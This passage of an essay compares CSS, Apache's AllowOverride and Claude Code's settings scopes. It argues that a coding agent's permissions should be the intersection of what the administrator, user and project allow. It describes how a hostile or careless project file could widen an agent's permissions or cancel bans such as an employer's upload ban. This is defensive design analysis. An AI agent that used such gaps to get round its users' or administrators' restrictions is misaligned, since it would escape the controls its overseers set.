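CSS therefore lets the author design the page and the reader override a few parts of it. It also compares the source and importance of two rules before their specificity, so an author can't override rules the reader has marked important by writing narrower ones. Under the AGENTS.md convention, by contrast, the nearest file takes precedence regardless of who wrote it.

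Readers did not get the veto immediately. A bug report from June 2000 shows that test versions of Mozilla's browser still let authors override readers' important rules. The reversal has lasted, and MDN's *Introduction to the CSS cascade* ranks readers' important rules above authors'.

CSS is only a partial model for agents because its worst outcome is usually an unreadable page. It also relies on readers knowing that they can mark a rule as important, while an agent program can treat every restriction as important automatically.

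### The intersection rule

Let Aₘ, Aᵤ and Aₚ be the sets of actions that the managed, user and project scopes allow without asking, and let Dₘ, Dᵤ and Dₚ be the sets that they deny. The set of actions that the agent may take without asking is then

E = (Aₘ ∩ Aᵤ ∩ Aₚ) − (Dₘ ∪ Dᵤ ∪ Dₚ)

Here ∩ gives the actions that appear in every set, and ∪ gives those that appear in at least one. An action runs without a prompt if every scope allows it and none denies it. The agent program blocks any action that a scope denies and asks the user about the rest.

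Whatever the project's file contains, E can include only actions that both the administrator and the user have allowed. A hostile project can still make the agent less useful by denying everything, but the user will notice that quickly and can stop using the project.

Under this rule, a scope with no allow list should count as allowing everything, as long as the program's defaults supply a real list when neither the administrator nor the user has one. If an absent list counted as empty, the agent would ask about every action in a repository without a settings file.

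For permissions that are limits instead of lists, the equivalent rule is to apply the strictest limit. Claude Code already does this for some settings. If several files cap how much effort the model may put into a request, the lowest cap applies. Claude Code can also accept, hold or refuse messages from the user's other sessions, and a project's setting for this applies only if it is stricter than the setting from the more trusted sources.

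### Three permission lists

Suppose Ana's employer allows linting, testing and pushing code, and denies uploads to outside servers. Ana allows testing and pushing. The project's file has one rule that allows every command and another that denies pushes.

Only testing and pushing appear in all three allow lists. The denied actions are pushing and uploading. Removing those leaves E = {test}.

An agent could also pool the three allow lists and then remove everything that any scope denies. A third method is to let the last file replace the others, with the project's file last because it is the nearest.

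| Action | Employer | Ana | Project | Intersection rule | Pooled allow lists | Last file wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lint | Allows | | Allows | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| Test | Allows | Allows | Allows | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Push | Allows | Allows | Allows and denies | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Deploy | | | Allows | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| Upload | Denies | | Allows | Blocked | Blocked | Runs |

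When the lists are pooled, the agent deploys code without asking, even though only the project allowed it. The employer's ban on uploads still works, but nobody thought to ban deployment. Pooling therefore protects people only against actions that someone has already banned.

Letting the last file replace the others is worse, because the project's file also cancels the employer's ban on uploads. Letting the employer's file replace the others would restore the upload ban, but the agent would then ignore the maintainers' ban on pushing code. Any method that picks one file discards the restrictions in the others.

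Pooling also makes it harder for Ana to restrict the agent in one project. *Stop asking me* (2026) points out that a short allow list in Claude Code's project local file doesn't remove a broader allowance in the user file. If Ana lets the agent push code everywhere but wants it only to run tests in an unfamiliar repository, she has to deny pushes there. Under the intersection rule, leaving pushes off the project's allow list would be enough.

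The intersection rule also has a drawback. The agent asks Ana about linting, even though linting is harmless, because she never added it to her own list.

Combining the lists with the formula is also not enough if the program fails to recognise an action, because real permission rules are less exact than sets. Claude Code compares a rule that denies a shell command with the command as the model wrote it, so the same command written in another form may not match. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for restrictions that must hold at the operating-system level.

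### Apache and the keys a folder may set

An administrator may prefer to stop the less trusted file from setting some values at all, rather than compare them. The Apache web server has long offered this option. The administrator controls the main configuration, but a folder of web pages can contain a file called .htaccess that changes the settings for that folder. On a shared server, customers can use these files to configure their own sites.

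Tenable's *CIS Apache HTTP Server 2.4 Benchmark v1.5.0 Level 1.audit* explains that a .htaccess file can override much of the server's configuration, including who has to log in and who has access. The administrator limits this with the AllowOverride setting. "All" makes Apache accept every setting that is valid in a .htaccess file, "None" makes it ignore the file, and the administrator can also permit particular groups of settings.

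AllowOverride separates the choice of which settings a folder's file may change from the choice of which value takes effect, while an order of precedence combines them. The administrator decides which settings the folder's file may change, and the file can still override the general configuration for those settings. A site owner can therefore have full control over one kind of setting and none over another. Git's protected configuration similarly keeps a repository from changing certain safety settings.

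Apache's developers changed the default from "All" to "None" in version 2.3.9, according to a copy of the change hosted by ETSI, a European standards organisation. Apache's notes on upgrading from version 2.2 to 2.4 also list the new default. If an administrator left the setting unspecified, each folder's file had the widest powers before the change and none after it.

The change probably affected fewer servers than that suggests, because the new default mattered most where nobody had set a value. Launchpad's bug report *Apace2 default configuration incorrect for allowoverride* shows that the Linux distribution Ubuntu already shipped Apache with "None" in its configuration files. One developer called those values sensible and secure, and another pointed out that any other value slows the server down.

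"None" discards a folder's restrictions along with any attempt to loosen the rules, a drawback that the intersection rule avoids. A site owner may use an .htaccess file to restrict access to a folder, and "None" makes the server ignore that file. In a bug report, a user of Apache 2.2.3 called it "a security disaster" that the server had ignored a folder's .htaccess file. The developers correctly replied that this was the documented behaviour.

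Claude Code has the same drawback in one place. An administrator can make managed settings the only settings files that supply permission rules. Claude Code then ignores both the allow and deny rules in Ana's file, so if she has banned the agent from reading a private folder, the ban stops working. Deny rules she passes on the command line still apply, because they can only restrict the agent. Anthropic's equivalent locks for network domains and MCP servers are better designed, because they ignore other files' allow lists but keep everyone's deny lists.

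### What a project can set in Claude Code

Claude Code has no single rule for its project settings. Anthropic decides key by key, and the results fall into four groups.

| What the project's file can do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Turn off the sandbox's protection of files, choose a launcher for background processes, relabel the models in the menu, supply a plugin's stored options |
| Only tighten | Block reads or writes outside the working folders, lower the cap on effort |
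| Override the user's value | Choose the model, show tips, select most permission modes, turn on an installed plugin |
| Add to a combined list | Allow rules, hooks, extra working folders, network domains for sandboxed commands |

Anthropic explains some of the bans in the first row. For example, Claude Code won't accept a plugin's stored options from a project because it inserts them into the definitions of hooks and MCP servers. The bans and the settings that a project can only tighten fit the intersection rule well. The third row mostly contains preferences, although plugins and permission modes don't belong there.

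The last row depends on the trust prompt. Until Ana trusts a folder, Claude Code applies the project's deny rules but not its allow rules. If D is everything that any scope denies, the agent can take the actions in (Aₘ ∪ Aᵤ) − D without asking, so the project can only narrow that set. After she accepts, the set becomes (Aₘ ∪ Aᵤ ∪ Aₚ) − D, so the project can also widen it. Claude Code also applies ask rules before allow rules. According to Anthropic, a more specific rule doesn't change that order, so a project can't use a narrow allow rule to get around a broad deny rule.

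A trusted project can add allow rules, name commands that fetch login credentials, and set environment variables, except those on a list of variables that a repository shouldn't control.

In version 2.1.251, Anthropic added to that list variables that choose where Claude Code writes its files. It added most telemetry variables in 2.1.282 and some variables that control dialogs in 2.1.290. The published list doesn't name PATH, the variable in Datadog's test, though Anthropic doesn't present the list as complete. Under Apache's newer default, by contrast, a folder's file can't change anything until someone permits it, so a setting that the developers overlook stays blocked.

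Ana can block reads outside her working folders, and a project can't lift that block even after she trusts the project. Folders that only the project has added don't count as working folders for this purpose. Claude Code also ignores any extra readable or writable paths that the project lists for sandboxed commands. The block is close to a reader's `!important` rule in CSS, but it is off by default and covers only file access.

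In other places Claude Code still treats a permission like a preference:

- **Plugins.** If Ana turns a plugin off in her user file and the project's file turns it on, the project's value applies. She has to turn it off again in her project local file. The project can't install the plugin for her, which limits the harm, but plugins can contain hooks and MCP servers, so her refusal should count everywhere.
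- **Permission modes.** *Stop asking me* notes that a project's ordinary mode overrides a user's stricter one, which refuses any action that would otherwise need a prompt. A project can also select the mode that edits files without asking. Anthropic has since added a separate setting that refuses such actions, and a repository can't change it.

Merging can be dangerous within a single entry too. A settings file can define a plugin marketplace by its web address and the credentials to access it. Before version 2.1.228, Claude Code merged two definitions of the same marketplace field by field, so one file's address could end up with another file's credentials. Now the definition from the higher-ranking file replaces the other one completely, which is safer because it keeps the address and credentials from the same file together.

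Other products combine these methods differently. According to its *Permission Rules*, CodeBuddy, another coding agent, merges permission rules from several scopes, including a file committed to the repository. In Visual Studio Code, the developer who creates a setting can declare its scope. A project can't change settings with the "application" or "machine" scope, and Restricted Mode blocks project changes to some others until the user trusts the folder. But if the developer forgets to declare a scope, a project can change the setting, so requiring every developer to choose one would be safer.

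### Four objections

Teams want the agent to behave the same way for everyone. Anthropic recommends committing the shared settings file so that everyone who clones the repository gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. If developers can narrow the shared permissions with their own lists, one developer's agent may run the tests immediately while another's stops to ask for approval.

However, most of the settings that make the code itself reproducible are preferences, such as the model, the formatting rules and the test command, and the project can still set those. Permissions mainly affect how often the agent stops. A team whose members trust one another can agree on a list of permissions and have an administrator deploy it. Whoever sets up an unattended job should supply its permissions rather than take them from the code the job will process.

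Maintainers also know best which commands their repository's tests need. Their allow list could save new contributors from approving those commands one at a time, but not under a strict intersection rule.

A project could instead propose a list of commands for the agent to run without asking. The agent would show Ana the list and add the commands she accepts to her own permissions for that project. If the maintainers later added a command, the agent would ask her about that one only. This uses the maintainers' knowledge without giving them authority over her machine. It adds a step to the first session, and she may accept a long list without reading it, but her approval would at least cover specific commands instead of everything in the folder.

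In a large repository, one rule may not suit every part of the project. The payments team, for example, may need its own test command and stricter limits than the rest of the company. A nearest-file rule handles the test command well, and the intersection rule lets the payments folder add its own bans. The team can't give itself wider permissions than the root of the repository allows, so it has to ask someone with authority over the whole project. That is inconvenient, but otherwise one team's settings could weaken protections that everyone else relies on.

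The hardest objection to answer is that strict defaults lead people to turn protection off. There is some anecdotal evidence of this from Apache. Freitag writes in *Limiting what htaccess files can do in Apache* that the usual advice for a .htaccess rule that doesn't work is to change AllowOverride from "None" to "All". In cPanel's *AllowOverride Apache 2.4 question*, an administrator whose website depends on its .htaccess file asks whether going back to "All" is a security risk. Neither source measures how many administrators switched, but the same could easily happen with agents. If the intersection rule produced so many prompts that Ana chose the mode that bypasses permission checks, she would be less safe than with pooled lists.

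The best reply is to make a small exception easier than a large one. Apache 2.4 added AllowOverrideList, which lets an administrator permit individual settings in .htaccess files, and administrators can also limit an exception to one folder. Freitag's observation suggests that people often choose "All" anyway, so the error message must also recommend the small exception. Similarly, when Claude Code blocks the agent from reading a file outside the working folders, it tells the model to ask the user to add just the file's folder, which leaves the block in place for everything else.
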